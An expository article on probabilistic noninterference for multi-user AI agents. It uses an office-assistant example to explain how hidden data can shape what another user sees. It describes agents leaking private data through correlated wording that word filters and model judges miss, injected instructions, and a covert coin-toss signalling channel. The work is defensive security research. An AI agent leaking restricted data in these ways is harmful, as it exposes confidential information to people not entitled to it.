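# Noninterference for AI agents: when should what one user sees be independent of data hidden from that user?

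## What does it mean for hidden data not to affect what a user sees?

Noninterference is a security property of computer systems that several people share. A system has this property for a given user if changing the data that user is not allowed to see does not change what the user observes. Computer scientists defined it in 1982 with operating systems, databases and message systems in mind. AI agents are programs built around a language model that read files, answer questions and take actions. Noninterference is now relevant to them because one agent often works from the data of many people with different permissions.

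Suppose a company runs such an assistant for its staff. Ana can open a folder that records whether the company plans an acquisition, but her colleague Ben can't. Ben asks the assistant to draft a plan for his department. The draft recommends a hiring freeze with probability 0.6 if the folder records a planned acquisition and 0.2 if it doesn't. Everything else is the same in both cases, and the draft never quotes the folder or mentions an acquisition. Ben's draft still depends on the folder, and if he knows how the assistant tends to respond, he can learn something from the draft about whether an acquisition is planned.

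For Ben, the folder is *hidden data*. His request, his department's budget and anything else he is allowed to open are *visible data*. The research literature calls the two "high" and "low". Ben's *view* is everything he can observe of one run of the system: replies, refusals, actions and, if the definition includes them, length and timing. We have to choose what the view includes because, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a system protects confidential data only relative to some model of what people can observe. To keep the arithmetic short, Ben's view here is only whether the draft recommends a freeze.

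### The definition for deterministic machines

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treated a computer as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command moves the machine from one state to the next, and the state determines what each user sees. The machine is deterministic, so the same commands always produce the same outputs. Write w for a sequence of commands from all users, purge(w) for what remains of it after deleting every command from a group G, and out(u, w) for what user u sees after w. The group G does not interfere with u if, for every sequence w,

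out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)).

So if Ana is the only member of G, removing everything she ever did from the history would leave Ben's screen unchanged. This requirement hides a file's existence as well as its contents. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with u, and the file did not exist at the start. The system will then always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done since. Likewise, if Ben asks the assistant whether there is an acquisition folder, the answer must not depend on whether Ana has created one.

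Deleting commands only covers hidden data that arrives through commands. If the folder was in storage before the first command, the formula places no restriction on it. Another way to state the property avoids this gap by comparing two runs that start from different hidden data. Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues (2025), in *WANILLA*, a tool that checks noninterference in WebAssembly code, give a compact version. Let S(x) be what the system outputs on input x, and let ≈ mean "agrees on everything the user may see". Then S has noninterference if, for all inputs x and x′,

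x ≈ x′ implies S(x) ≈ S(x′).

Hidden data does not affect what a user sees if any two inputs with the same visible data give the same visible output. In the example, x is the company's data with an acquisition planned, and x′ is the same data with none planned. Ben's request and budget are the same in x and x′, so his draft must be the same too.

The formula constrains only the visible part of the output. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a program may read, compute with and modify private data, provided the visible outputs reveal nothing improper about it. The assistant can therefore work on the acquisition for Ana under the same condition.

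### Why permissions and word filters fall short

Companies normally protect a folder with access control, a set of rules on who may read which file. These rules stop Ben from opening the folder, but they do not stop the assistant from writing him a draft that the folder has influenced. The assistant may read the folder because it works for Ana, and Ben may read the assistant's drafts, so no rule is broken. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that to protect the folder by access control alone, the company would have to give access only to programs that will not leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and several universities and companies, applies this point to agents. A sandbox only controls whether an agent can get at some information, and a separate control is needed for what the agent does with it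 afterwards. That control is hard to build because language models mix all their inputs.

Another common safeguard is to search the output for the secret itself. A filter that scans Ben's draft for the word "acquisition" or the target's name finds nothing and lets the draft through. Sabelfeld and Myers give a small program whose leak such a search would also miss. The program sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 if a secret number is odd. It never copies the secret number, but anyone who reads the variable can tell whether the number is odd.

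Alpay and Alpay (2026) use this kind of search in *AgentSecBench*, a set of security tests for agents. They plant a marker string in data that the caller has no right to see, and count a violation when the string appears in the response. A match proves that something leaked, but they note that the test can miss leaks in which the model paraphrases the secret or discloses something correlated with it.

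*Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) measured how much private information gets past a more capable filter, a language-model judge that looked for disclosures of private items. A shopping agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B received pairs of tasks with the same shopping request but different private details about the customer. A larger model then saw only what the merchant would see and guessed which details were the true ones. Its score, the distinguishing advantage, is twice the success rate minus one, so guessing by coin toss scores 0 on average and always guessing correctly scores 1. Even in episodes that the judge passed as clean, the larger model scored 0.23 and 0.29. In one such episode, the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store's own assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

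Training the agent not to mention private items did not solve this. The rate of mentions fell to 0.02 within 16 training steps, but the advantage stayed between 0.31 and 0.88. The advantage reached zero only once the agent stopped answering the store's assistant. These tasks were simulated, and the agent leaked little in this way when it wrote only a single message, so the size of the effect will vary a good deal between applications. But because the effect exists, a word search that finds no private items in the agent's messages is not evidence of noninterference.

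### One run is never enough

An auditor with a complete record of Ben's session, including every file the assistant opened, can check access control by comparing each operation with the rights of whoever requested it. The same record may not be enough to check noninterference, which depends on what the assistant would have done if the folder's contents had been different. The assistant may have recommended a freeze because Ben's budget is short, and would have done so whatever the folder said. Or it may be that it would have recommended new hires if the folder had recorded no acquisition. The record can be the same in both cases.

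*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) made this distinction precise. Access control is a *trace property*, meaning that each trace, the complete record of one execution, passes or fails by itself, and a system complies if all its traces pass. Noninterference is a *hyperproperty*, a property of the whole set of traces a system can produce, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system allows. A limit on average response time is a more familiar example, since you can't tell from a single response whether the system meets it.

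A tester can disprove noninterference for a deterministic machine with a single pair of runs, by changing only the hidden data and getting a different visible output. Pairs with matching visible outputs prove noninterference only if they cover every possible input, since an untested pair might differ. A proof therefore normally has to come from analyzing how the system works.

*AgentTell* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for agents that operate a web browser, applies similar reasoning to behaviour. The agent sees a secret during one task and makes a choice in a later one. If it picks the option that corresponds to the secret, the benchmark counts a leak in that session. But an agent that always prefers that option would also pick it, so one session cannot show that the choice depends on the secret. Showing this requires varying the secret across many sessions and comparing the distributions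 of choices.

### Where the probabilities come from

The 1982 definition assumes one output per input, and an agent built on a language model does not normally behave that way. The model receives a *context*, which is all the text and data supplied to it for this reply. The context reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. If x is the context and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of a reply y, the probability of the whole reply is the product

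p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The 0.6 in the example is the sum of p(y | x) over every possible draft y that recommends a hiring freeze.

Each factor in the product is conditioned on x, so if x includes the folder's text, that text can shift any of the factors. Many small shifts in wording and emphasis can add up to the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 without any one sentence revealing the folder. The company might add an instruction to the context telling the model to ignore the folder when it writes for Ben. Alpay and Alpay explain that this guarantees nothing, because the model processes trusted and untrusted text as one sequence, and a delimiter or a warning is just more text in that sequence. The instruction may well bring 0.6 closer to 0.2, but nothing in the computation forces the two to be equal. The company could instead keep the folder out of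 x with a *mediator*, a component outside the model that controls which data reach the model and which outputs leave it.

Because of the random draws, Ben can ask for the same draft twice, with the folder unchanged, and get a freeze the first time but not the second. If we required identical outputs, even a system that never read the folder would fail. *Probabilistic noninterference* instead requires the probability distribution over what Ben sees to be the same whatever the folder contains.

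### Measuring the dependence

When two distributions are not equal, it helps to know how far apart they are. The *total variation distance* between distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, taken over all events E.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single observation always tells them apart. For a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Let P be the distribution of Ben's view with an acquisition planned, and Q the distribution without one. P gives 0.6 to a freeze and 0.4 to no freeze, and Q gives 0.2 and 0.8. So

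TV(P, Q) = ½ (|0.6 − 0.2| + |0.4 − 0.8|) = 0.4.

He and colleagues prove that if the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + TV), which here is 0.7. Ben's best strategy is to guess "acquisition" when he sees a freeze and "no acquisition" otherwise. This makes him right 60% of the time if there is an acquisition and 80% of the time if there is none, which averages to 70%. Without the draft, he would be right half the time.

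The 0.7 depends on the even odds. If Ben starts by thinking an acquisition has a 10% chance, a freeze raises that to 25% (0.06 out of 0.24). He has learned something, but his best guess is still "no acquisition", which is right nine times in ten with or without the draft. The total variation distance is 0.4 in both situations because it depends on the assistant's behaviour, not on what Ben believed beforehand.

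The distance depends on how much of the draft one counts. He and colleagues also show that processing a view, such as by reducing it to a yes or no, never increases the distance. Since the 0.4 comes from one yes-or-no fact about the draft, the distance for the full text is at least 0.4 and could be much larger.

### What the property leaves open

Ben could still find out about the acquisition even if the distance were zero. He might notice in the shared calendar that investment bankers have booked a meeting room for three weeks, and infer that an acquisition is planned. The model might also infer this using only data that Ben is allowed to see, and correctly write that the company seems to be preparing an acquisition. Noninterference still holds if the model would have written this with the same probability had the folder recorded no acquisition and the visible data stayed the same. Goguen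 and Meseguer state that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorized information from authorized information. They also don't try to describe what users learn outside the system, such as what Ana might tell Ben over lunch.

He and colleagues similarly split what a view reveals about a private fact, in their theory, into the part that the information needed for the task already reveals and the part that the view adds. An agent that must reveal the task information to do its job cannot avoid the first part. Making its behaviour independent of the private fact, with the task information held fixed, removes only the second part.

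The property is also no measure of usefulness, since an assistant that sent everyone a blank page would satisfy it perfectly.

The same mathematics expresses integrity when untrusted data takes the place of hidden data. Sabelfeld and Myers credit this duality to Biba. Integrity means that changing what an outsider wrote must not change what the system does. For agents, this is protection against injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker plants in a web page or document for the model to follow. Alpay and Alpay define this protection as a limit on how far untrusted text can change the probability of a forbidden output.

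## Why compare distributions of outputs rather than the outputs themselves?

Ben's assistant could write many drafts for each state of the folder, so we have to decide what should stay the same when the folder changes. It could be the draft itself, the set of possible drafts, the draft produced by a given sequence of random draws, or the probability of each draft.

Three versions of the assistant show how these definitions differ. The *leaky* assistant, from the running example, recommends a hiring freeze with probability 0.6 if the company plans an acquisition and 0.2 if it doesn't. The *blind* assistant never receives the folder and recommends a freeze with probability 0.3 in both cases. The *masked* assistant receives the folder and tosses a fair coin that nobody else sees. On heads it recommends a freeze only if the company plans an acquisition, and on tails only if the company doesn't.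 This would be bad advice, but Ben gets a freeze recommendation half the time whatever the folder contains, so he learns nothing about the folder from the draft. Under a suitable definition, the leaky assistant should fail and the other two should pass.

| What must stay the same | Blind | Leaky | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | fails | fails | fails |
| The set of possible outputs | passes | passes | passes |
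| The output for every fixed seed | passes | fails | fails |
| The distribution of outputs | passes | fails | passes |

### Requiring the same output

Even the blind assistant fails this test. If Ben asks it for the same draft twice, the two versions will differ on the freeze with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the full texts will almost never match word for word.

A mismatch between two of the leaky assistant's drafts is also poor evidence of the leak. The drafts disagree about the freeze 56% of the time if the company starts planning an acquisition after the first draft and before the second, and 48% of the time if the folder records the same planned acquisition for both. A tester who sees one disagreement can't tell whether the folder or the random draws caused it.

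In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong discuss a program that reads a secret and then outputs 0 or 1. The program is secure if an independent coin toss decides the output, even though two runs may differ, but it may leak the secret if the secret decides the output. A definition of security for systems with random behaviour has to distinguish these two cases.

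### Requiring the same possible outputs

One way to allow for varying outputs is to ask only which outputs are possible. Sutherland proposed a condition of this kind, *nondeducibility*, in 1986. Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, state it in terms of worlds, which for our purposes are complete descriptions of possible runs. Let g(w) be what Ben sees in world w, and let k(w) be the hidden data in that world. No information flows from the hidden data to Ben if, for any two worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ with

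g(w″) = g(w) and k(w″) = k(w′).

So every view Ben could have is compatible with every possible state of the hidden data, and he can never rule one out.

McCullough's *generalized noninterference*, from 1987, covers systems that exchange inputs and outputs with their users over time. It requires that, for any two runs, there is some possible run in which Ben's inputs and outputs match those in the first, and the inputs of the users with access to hidden data match those in the second. Halpern and O'Neill show that this is nondeducibility with those users' inputs as the hidden data. Computer scientists call such definitions *possibilistic* because they depend only on what can happen, not on how often it happens.

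For a language model, a possibilistic definition can be almost empty. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the sampler draws that token with probability

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a positive setting called the *temperature*. An exponential is never zero, so apart from rounding, every token has a positive probability whatever the context contains. The same is true of every string of tokens up to the length limit. The set of possible replies is therefore the same for every state of the folder. Even an assistant with instructions to copy the folder into Ben's draft would pass, because it could conceivably write any other draft instead.

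Many systems truncate the distribution by discarding the least likely tokens before sampling. The sets of possible replies can then differ, so a possibilistic definition will detect some leaks. But the leaky assistant still passes if Ben's view is only the recommendation, because it could recommend either a freeze or no freeze in both cases.

Ben can learn a lot from an assistant that passes. Suppose he thinks an acquisition is as likely as not, and the leaky assistant recommends a freeze. By Bayes' rule,

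P(acquisition | freeze) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Each draft that recommends a freeze multiplies the odds of an acquisition by 0.6/0.2 = 3. If Ben gets three independent drafts, each a new sample from the same context, and all of them recommend a freeze, the odds are 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. A draft that doesn't recommend a freeze also changes the odds, by halving them. No number of drafts lets Ben rule out either possibility, which is all that nondeducibility requires.

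Halpern and O'Neill give a more extreme case. One user types a word picked at random from a list of n words, and the system displays it on another user's screen. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray disrupts the transmission and the screen shows a random word from the list instead. Any displayed word is compatible with any typed word, so the system is secure in the possibilistic sense. But seeing a word raises the second user's probability that it was the one typed from 1/n to 1 − ε(n − 1)/n. With 1,000 words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, that probability rises from 0.001 to 0.99.

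A possibilistic definition sometimes captures only part of what an observer learns. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2010) gives an example with three boxes. One holds two black balls, one holds a ball of each colour, and one holds two white balls. A program picks a box at random and draws a white ball from it. A possibilistic definition captures that the draw rules out the box with two black balls, but not that it makes the box with two white balls twice as likely as the mixed box (2/3 against 1/3).

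### Requiring the same output for every seed

We could also keep the comparison between single outputs but hold the randomness fixed. A program normally gets its random numbers from a generator that computes them from a starting value, the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. If v is the visible data, h the hidden data and u the seed, the output is a function F(v, h, u). We can then require

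F(v, h, u) = F(v, h′, u) for every v, h, h′ and u.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, similarly separate an agent's program from its randomness. Their deterministic interpreter for agent programs looks up each of the model's replies in a table. They prove that drawing the whole table at random before running the interpreter gives the same distribution of results as their probabilistic definition of the language, which samples each reply when the agent needs it.

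If a system meets the seed condition and the seed is chosen independently of the hidden data, its output distribution does not depend on that data. The probability of a draft is the probability of drawing a seed that produces it. If the same seeds produce the draft for h and for h′, its probability is the same for both.

The leaky assistant fails, as it should. Suppose its sampler draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the assistant recommends a freeze if u is below 0.6 when the company plans an acquisition, or below 0.2 when it doesn't. Any seed that gives a u between 0.2 and 0.6 then leads to a freeze recommendation only when the company plans an acquisition.

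The masked assistant fails too, although it tells Ben nothing. Write s = 1 if the company plans an acquisition and s = 0 if it doesn't, r = 0 for heads and r = 1 for tails, and let an output of 1 mean a freeze. The output is s ⊕ r, where ⊕ is *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same:

| | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing s changes the output in both columns, so the outputs differ for every seed. But each row has one 0 and one 1, and the two values of r are equally likely, so the probability of a freeze is one half in both rows. The seed condition is sufficient but not necessary for equal distributions.

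A tester who uses this condition also has to fix the random numbers behind a program's choices, rather than the choices themselves. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if a secret number is even, and with probability 0.01 if it is odd. One of their security conditions fixes a list of choices in advance, such as left, right, right. If we treat the program's random choice as one of these, the program passes, because going left gives 0 whether the number is even or odd. But the probability of going left depends on the secret. If we instead fix a uniform random number u, and the program goes left when u is below 0.99 for an even number or 0.01 for an odd one, the outputs differ for 98% of seeds. For a language model, the corresponding mistake would be to fix the tokens that the sampler drew instead of the random numbers used to draw them.

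### When the seed condition matters

The masked assistant protects the folder only if the coin stays secret and the assistant tosses it again for each draft. If Ben sees how the coin landed, he can compute s from a single draft. If the assistant uses the same toss for two drafts and the second recommendation is different, Ben knows that the folder has changed. The seed condition rules out both leaks, so it is the right requirement for a system that lets callers choose the seed, records it where they can read it, or reuses it.

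The random bit can also help leak secrets if someone on the hidden side sees it. O'Neill and colleagues take an example from Wittbold and Johnson, in which a program picks a random bit x, shows it to a user with access to secrets, reads a bit y from that user, and outputs x ⊕ y to a user without access. To pass on a secret bit z, the first user enters y = z ⊕ x, and the program outputs x ⊕ z ⊕ x, which is z. She can send as many bits as she likes this way, yet generalized noninterference still holds because each output is possible with either value of y. If x is a fair coin toss and the program doesn't show it to her, the outputs have the same distribution whatever she does.

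O'Neill and colleagues found a related problem with a shared list of random choices. One of their programs makes an extra choice if the secret is 0, then uses the next choice on the list to decide its public output. If the list starts with 1, 0, the output equals the secret. They use separate lists for choices that depend on secrets and choices that affect public output, and suggest separate streams of pseudorandom numbers in practice. If the list is fair, random and unknown to the observer, skipping an entry does not change the distribution of the output, so this problem also arises only when somebody can predict the randomness.

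### Setting the temperature to zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the sampling formula puts all the probability on the token with the highest score, and software normally treats a setting of zero as an instruction to always take that token. The same context can still give different replies at this setting, because the numerical results can vary with the load on the server. The definition for deterministic machines, which requires equal outputs, is therefore too strict even at temperature zero.

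A repeatable assistant can still leak, sometimes more than one whose outputs vary. Suppose the leaky assistant's recommendation depends on one token, which is "freeze" with probability 0.6 if the company plans an acquisition and 0.2 if it doesn't, and "hire" otherwise. At temperature zero, the assistant recommends a freeze exactly when an acquisition is planned. Ben can then tell from one draft whether there is a plan, and the total variation distance rises from 0.4 to 1. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, the assistant would recommend a freeze in both cases at temperature zero, and the difference would disappear.

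Comparing distributions also works for deterministic systems. A deterministic system's distribution gives probability 1 to a single output, so two such distributions are equal only if the outputs are equal. Garby and colleagues prove a version of this for their own definition, which matches the standard deterministic one when the model is deterministic.

### Requiring the same distribution

Let Y be Ben's view, and write P(Y ∈ E | v, h) for the probability that his view falls in some set of views E when the visible data is v and the hidden data is h. A system has *probabilistic noninterference* for Ben if, for every v, every h and h′ that could occur with v, and every E,

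P(Y ∈ E | v, h) = P(Y ∈ E | v, h′).

This is the same as a total variation distance of 0 between the two distributions. The blind assistant passes because it recommends a freeze with probability 0.3 in both cases, and the masked assistant passes because it does so with probability 0.5 in both. The leaky assistant fails because its probability is 0.6 in one case and 0.2 in the other.

The definition refers only to how the system behaves. But it is equivalent to a statement about what Ben can learn: given the visible data, his view is independent of the hidden data, whatever he believed beforehand. Write π(h | v) for the probability Ben gives to h when he knows v but has not yet seen the draft. This is his *prior*. After he sees a view y, Bayes' rule gives

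P(h | v, y) = P(y | v, h) π(h | v) / Σₖ P(y | v, k) π(k | v),

where k runs over all possible states of the hidden data. If the system has probabilistic noninterference, P(y | v, h) is the same number for every h. It cancels from the top and bottom, the remaining probabilities in the sum add up to 1, and the result is π(h | v). Ben's beliefs are exactly what they were before he saw the draft.

For the other direction, suppose the system does not have the property. Then for some v there are two states h and h′ and a view y with P(y | v, h) ≠ P(y | v, h′). Take a prior that gives one half to each. After Ben sees y, his probability for h is

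P(y | v, h) / (P(y | v, h) + P(y | v, h′)),

which is not one half. So there is a prior under which the view and the hidden data are dependent, and the two statements are equivalent.

The words "whatever he believed beforehand" are necessary because under some priors the dependence would not show. If Ben is already certain that the company plans an acquisition, no draft from the leaky assistant will change his mind. The designer of a system also rarely knows the prior. Halpern and O'Neill point out that a teenager and an adult will not type the same words with the same frequencies, so they require secrecy under every probability distribution in a set.

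The condition "given the visible data" is just as important. If Ben already puts the chance of an acquisition at 80% because he saw the bankers' booking in the shared calendar, probabilistic noninterference guarantees only that the draft won't change that estimate.

Independence is symmetric, and so is nondeducibility. If Ben's view rules out nothing about the hidden data, the hidden data rules out nothing about Ben's view. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, concluded that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing, not of information flow. Halpern and O'Neill show that symmetry doesn't have to prevent Ana from reading Ben's drafts, because we can choose which part of her information to protect. If the hidden data is only the folder's contents, Ben's view has to be independent of those contents, and Ana may still see everything Ben does.

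### What an observer can know

Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy in terms of what Ben knows about the data hidden from him. In the possibilistic version, he must consider every state of the hidden data possible, whatever he sees. In the probabilistic version, his probability for each state must stay the same whatever he sees. They show that this holds exactly when Ben's observations don't change his probability for any fact that depends only on the hidden data, such as "the company plans an acquisition".

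They also explain how to state this without a prior, using the idea of *evidence*. Someone hands you a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. Those tosses have probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is fair, which is overwhelming evidence for the double-headed coin. To turn this into a probability that the coin is double-headed, you need to know how likely that was before the tosses. If it was α, the answer is

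α / (α + (1 − α)/2¹⁰⁰⁰).

An observation provides no evidence if it is equally likely under every hypothesis. If the hypotheses are the possible states of the folder, then requiring that Ben's view never provide evidence is the same as requiring that his view have the same distribution for every state. Halpern and O'Neill prove that an observer obtains no evidence about other people's initial choices exactly when those choices stay secret under every prior that makes them independent of the observer's own choice. Without that independence, the observer would learn something about the others' choices just by making their own.

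Requiring equal distributions also avoids a dispute about how to measure leaks. McIver and colleagues list four measures, including the chance of guessing a secret in one attempt, the average number of guesses needed, and Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Which of two programs counts as more secure can depend on the measure, and the general view is that none is always more sensitive than the others. If the distributions are equal, though, Ben's beliefs don't change, so he has learned nothing by any of the four measures.

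### From multi-user computers to AI agents

Gray (1992) developed a general model of probabilistic computer systems and gave two definitions of information-flow security in it. Gray and Syverson, in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, then expressed information-flow security in a logic of time, probability and knowledge. As Halpern and O'Neill restate Gray and Syverson's definition, a system must hide how privileged users behave, so each possible observation by an unprivileged user must have the same probability whatever strategy the privileged users follow. This rules out Wittbold and Johnson's program, because the strategy "enter z ⊕ x" gives different outputs for z = 0 and z = 1. Halpern and O'Neill prove that this definition is equivalent to their own conditions on evidence and secrecy.

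The difference between possible and probable outputs also caused trouble in programs with several threads, which are parts that take turns to run. Smith and Volpano had designed rules that guaranteed possibilistic noninterference in such programs. In *Probabilistic noninterference in a concurrent language* (1999), they found that programs that followed these rules could still leak through timing if the computer chose the next thread at random. For example, a secret that delays one thread can change the odds of which thread writes its result last, even if both orders remain possible. Volpano and Smith described how to remove these leaks without making the rules more restrictive. In *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs*, Sabelfeld and Sands generalized the property so that it holds for any method of choosing the next thread.

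Some researchers use a stricter comparison called *bisimulation*, which requires two systems to match step by step, including the points at which they make their choices. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and Bernardo, 2025) uses it for systems that combine probabilistic choices with choices that have no assigned probabilities. Whether the extra strictness is useful depends on what an observer can see. O'Neill and colleagues give a program that always outputs 0 and then either 1 or 2. A secret determines whether it picks the second number before or after it outputs the 0. A user who sees only the outputs can't tell the difference if the probabilities match, but a definition based on bisimulation rejects the program. Ben sees only what the assistant sends him, so comparing distributions is enough for his view.

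Garby and colleagues apply the definition to agents built on language models. Two inputs that look the same to an observer should give the same distribution over the results the observer may see. They prove a slightly weaker property for every program in their language, because hidden data may affect whether a run finishes. The total variation distance between the two distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 2% of runs fail to finish in one case and 4% in the other, the distance is at most 0.03. A run that a security check blocks also produces no result in their language, so hidden data may influence whether Ben gets an answer. The definition above is stricter on this point because it includes refusals in Ben's view.

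### Ben only ever sees one draft

A user can learn about hidden data from a single output without observing the distribution it came from. Ben gets one draft, which either recommends a freeze or doesn't, and he can't tell from it that the probability of a freeze recommendation was 0.6. A tester would have to sample many drafts to estimate that probability. But Ben can interpret his draft using what he knows about how the assistant tends to respond, and that was enough to raise his confidence from 50% to 75%.

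Users can estimate the distribution by asking repeatedly. With 20 independent drafts from the leaky assistant, Ben should expect about 12 freezes if the company plans an acquisition and about four if it doesn't. Twelve freezes and eight drafts without one multiply the odds of an acquisition by 3¹² / 2⁸, or about 2,000, while four freezes and 16 drafts without one divide them by about 800. Twenty colleagues could learn the same thing by each asking once and comparing drafts. O'Neill and colleagues assume that users with the same permissions may collaborate, and treat them as one user with their combined knowledge.

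If the distributions are equal, Ben learns nothing about the folder by requesting repeated drafts. The probability of a sequence of independent drafts is the product of their individual probabilities. If none of those probabilities depends on the folder's contents, neither does the product, however many drafts he requests. This argument applies only when each draft is a new sample from the same context. If the agent remembers earlier requests, the distributions to compare are those of the whole conversation.

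## What has to be compared when the agent converses, acts and remembers?

If an assistant remembers its earlier replies, its later ones are no longer independent samples. Suppose Ben asks on Monday and again on Tuesday whether his department should freeze hiring. On Monday the assistant tosses a fair coin to decide. On Tuesday it repeats Monday's recommendation if the company plans an acquisition. Otherwise, it tosses the coin again.

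The assistant recommends a freeze with probability one half on each day, whatever the folder records. A tester who compares only the Monday replies for the two states of the folder, and then only the Tuesday replies, finds a total variation distance of 0 both times. But the pairs of replies have different probabilities:

| Monday, then Tuesday | Acquisition planned | No acquisition |
|---|---|---|
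| freeze, freeze | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| freeze, no freeze | 0 | 1/4 |
| no freeze, freeze | 0 | 1/4 |
| no freeze, no freeze | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The distance between the two columns is ½ × 4 × ¼ = ½. If the recommendations differ, Ben knows that the company isn't planning an acquisition. If they match, the odds of an acquisition double.

The comparison has to cover the *joint distribution* of Ben's view, which gives the probability of every complete sequence of things he could see. Even comparing replies in pairs can miss a leak. Suppose the assistant decides two recommendations by coin toss and picks a third so that the number of freezes is odd exactly when the company plans an acquisition. Any two of the three look like independent coin tosses, but all three together reveal whether an acquisition is planned. The same trick works for a conversation of any length, with the leak detectable only when all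 the replies are compared together.

We can still check a conversation one message at a time if we take account of what came before. For replies y₁, …, yₙ and hidden data h,

P(y₁, …, yₙ | h) = P(y₁ | h) · P(y₂ | y₁, h) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, h).

The joint distribution is the same for every h if each factor is the same for every h, given any history Ben could have seen. In the example, the leak appears in the Tuesday factor. After a freeze on Monday, the probability of a freeze on Tuesday is 1 if the company plans an acquisition and ½ if it doesn't.

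### Actions and memory

An agent also does things that Ben can see without reading a reply. If it moves a meeting in the shared calendar and Ben opens the calendar an hour later, the new entry is part of his view. O'Neill and colleagues represent a run as a list of *events*, each an input or an output on some channel. A user's view is the part of that list on channels the user can access. Users in this model see the order of events but not the time between them, although adding a clock tick at every step would let them see that too.

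When an agent has memory, whether a comparison reveals a leak can depend on when the comparison starts. Suppose the assistant read the folder for Ana last week and wrote a summary in its own notes. Because the summary is derived from hidden data, it is hidden data too. Today the assistant writes a draft for Ben using the notes, without opening the folder. A tester who changes the folder today but leaves the notes alone will see no change in Ben's draft. To find the leak, the tester has to change the folder before the assistant writes the notes and then run everything that follows.

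### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Ben also chooses his next question after reading the assistant's earlier answers. The property has to hold for every way he might base his questions on those answers, because nobody can know in advance which one he will use.

For exact equality, this turns out to add nothing to a test of every prepared list of questions. Suppose Ben picks each question xᵢ by some rule from what he has seen so far. The probability of a conversation that follows his rule is the product of the terms

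P(yᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h).

If Ben had written down the same questions beforehand, the probability of the same answers would be the same product. So if no prepared list gives a distribution that depends on h, no rule does either. This assumes only that the assistant can't react to questions Ben hasn't asked yet.

The argument fails for distances that are small but not zero, and in practice a tester can only establish that a distance is small. Suppose the assistant puts a random reference number between 000 and 999 on its first reply. If Ben quotes that number in his next message, the assistant reopens its working notes and recommends a freeze if and only if the company plans an acquisition. Otherwise it tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend one. A test script that always quotes 417 has one chance in a thousand of matching, so the distance under that script is 0.001, whereas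 the distance is 1 if Ben copies the number from the reply.

### Signalling through a random choice

People with access to the folder can also react to what they see, and for them prepared lists are not enough, even for exact equality. The exclusive-or program described earlier, from Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, leaks in this way because it shows the user with access to secrets a random bit before she enters her own. A similar thing could happen in an ordinary office. The assistant prepares a report for Ana and Ben and tosses a fair coin to choose layout A or layout B. It shows Ana the result, she clicks "keep" or "swap", and Ben receives the report. If they have agreed that A means 0 and B means 1, Ana can send him any bit she likes:

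| Coin toss gives | Ana's click to send 0 | Ben gets | Ana's click to send 1 | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep | A | swap | B |
| B | swap | A | keep | B |

Suppose a tester fixes Ana's clicks in advance. Ben gets A half the time whether she always keeps the layout or always swaps it. With any prepared list of clicks, the layouts Ben receives are independent fair coin tosses, so the tester finds no dependence. A log of her clicks wouldn't reveal the message either, because each click is "swap" half the time whichever bit she sends. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the program never receives the secret as an input or as stored data. The secret is only in the rule Ana uses to choose her clicks.

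Ben's questions don't cause this problem because his view contains everything he reacts to. Ana reacts to a coin toss that Ben can't see, so the probability of his view is an average over the two results of the toss. If she follows a prepared list, her click doesn't depend on the coin and the average is the same for every list, but the average changes when she reacts to the coin.

Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, compare this program with one that differs only in the order of two steps. If the user has to enter her bit before she sees the random one, she can't react to it, so the leak disappears. In the office version, Ana would have to click before she saw the layout. They trace the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who showed that a channel can carry more when the sender has extra information.

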